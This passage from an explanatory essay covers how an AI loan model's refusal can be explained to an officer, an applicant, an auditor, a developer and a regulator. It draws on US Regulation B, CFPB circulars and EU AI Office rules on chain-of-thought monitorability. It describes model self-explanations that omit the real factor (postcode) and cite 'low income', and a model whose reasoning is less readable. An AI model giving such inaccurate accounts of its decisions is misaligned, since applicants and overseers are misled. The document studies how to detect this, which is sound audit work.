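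The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even one whose connection to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

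"Low income" resembles the reasons these notices usually give, so a model could easily write a notice that seemed to comply but broke the rule by omitting the principal reason. An accurate notice could be as short as "postcode", since the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The American duty is narrower than the European one in this respect. Citing the postcode might also expose the bank to a discrimination claim, which gives it a motive to cite low income instead.

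The commentary requires something similar of human decision-makers. When an officer uses her own judgement, the reasons given must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that she actually reviewed. Credit law therefore largely avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticise.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender must give accurate reasons even if its algorithm is complex. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it isn't the real one. Circulars are guidance, and their status can change quickly; in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any circular.

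### What developers disclose about written reasoning

A bank that wants to use a model's chain of thought as evidence needs to know how much of the model's reasoning appears there, and usually only the developer can study this properly. The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the 2025 paper, and OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is less readable.

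Constantin explains that Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to send the office a report on each of their most advanced models. The report should include information that bears on whether safeguards still work, and the code's example is a less legible chain of thought. The bank and the applicant may never see the report, since it goes to the regulator. It also describes the model in general and can't show whether the reasoning behind one refusal was complete.

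Under the text on EUR-Lex, the AI Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers to make companies provide access to their AI systems, explain them, and keep data and documents, and to appoint outside auditors. A company risks a fine if it answers the office's request with misleading information, so it would be unwise to pass on a model's account of itself unchecked. These powers mainly cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, along with very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude certain systems provided by financial institutions, so national authorities would usually oversee a bank's own loan model.

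American rules on evidence are looser. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify how those incidents must be investigated or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and still be unable to give investigators a copy of the model to test.

### One refusal, five audiences

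People in different roles need different things from an explanation. Mittelstadt cites a scheme by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, that distinguishes six types of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, and the steps taken on fairness, on safety and performance, and on social impact. A model asked "why?" normally gives only a rationale. In the loan case, five audiences have a reason to ask for an explanation.

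| Audience | Question | Explanation that answers it | Check that would back it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the loan officer) | Should I follow this recommendation? | The figures behind it, and error rates on similar cases | Compare the figures with the form and the error rates with known outcomes |
| Person affected (the applicant) | Why did the bank refuse me, and what can I do? | The few factors that made the difference, and how to challenge the decision | Resubmit her application with one detail changed at a time |
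| Auditor | Does the model treat some groups unfairly? | The pattern across many decisions, and how often stated reasons omit it | Repeat the changes on many applications, with controls |
| Developer | What in the model causes this, and can we remove it? | An account of the internal causes | Intervene inside the network, then repeat the audit |
| Regulator | Does the bank obey the law, and who is responsible? | Documents on the system, its tests and the people in charge | Obtain the records and have independent experts repeat the tests |

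**The loan officer** has a few minutes for each case. The experiments on readers suggest that a persuasive paragraph would make her accept more wrong recommendations, so figures linked to the entries on the form would serve her better. The bank could also give her a button that resubmits an application 20 times with a chosen entry changed. At the rates in the analyst's table, the model would refuse this applicant about 16 times out of 20 with the applicant's real postcode and 6 times out of 20 with the other one. A gap that wide is enough to send the case to a colleague for review. The bank would have to choose which entries to vary, because an officer who doesn't suspect the postcode won't think of changing it.

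**The applicant** could receive an explanation like this: "The main reason was your postcode. With a different one, the model would probably have approved you. A higher income would have made almost no difference." A language model could write this from the test results. She can't easily move house, so the most useful thing she learns is that she has grounds for a complaint. To pursue it, she needs the name of someone at the bank who can reconsider the decision and the address of an outside authority. She can't rerun the model and has to rely on the bank's account of the tests, which is a good reason for someone independent to repeat them.

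The auditor wants to know whether the applicant's case is typical. She might take 1,000 past applications, 400 of which the model refused, and run them again with every postcode replaced by one from a wealthier district. If refusals fall to 310, but stay close to 400 when she reruns the applications unchanged, the postcode affects many decisions besides this applicant's. She can then read the model's explanations for the applications that went from refusal to approval. If only one in ten mentions the postcode, she knows roughly how often the bank's letters would mislead people.

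She still has to find out what the postcode stands for. She can swap postcodes between districts with the same default rate but a different ethnic make-up. If refusals still change, default rates can't be the whole explanation. All of this requires the original applications and the version of the model that decided them. Mittelstadt calls this requirement traceability, and points out that without the right records nobody can work out an explanation afterwards.

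**The developer** has to fix the problem the auditor found. The easiest fix is to delete the postcode from the form, but a street name or the branch where the applicant applied may carry the same information. Measurements inside the network could show, for example, that the model uses the address to estimate living costs, and that this estimate lowers its assessment of what she can afford. The developer could suppress that step and repeat the auditor's swaps. If refusals now stay near 400 whichever postcode is on the form, the fix has removed the postcode's effect, though it may have done so by refusing people from wealthier districts more often. The developer should therefore compare who gets refused before and after. Self-explanations are useful here because they are easy to collect. If the model occasionally mentions living costs, the developer can test whether they affect its decisions,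 even if most of its explanations are wrong.

The regulator has to judge the bank as well as the model. It needs to know who approved the system, what tests they ran, what they found, and whether anyone repeated the tests after the last update. It can also check the refusal letters. For example, an independent expert could take 200 at random and rerun each application, changing only the factor the letter gives as the reason. If 150 of the letters cite low income, and raising the income changes only six of those decisions, the regulator has strong grounds to question whether the bank's stated reasons are accurate. The expert would then look for the factors that do change the decisions.

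If the postcode is one of them, another body may take up the question of discrimination. Under the amended AI Act, national authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it, if they need the documents for their work. An equality body could use this power to get the results of the auditor's swaps without waiting for the applicant to complain.
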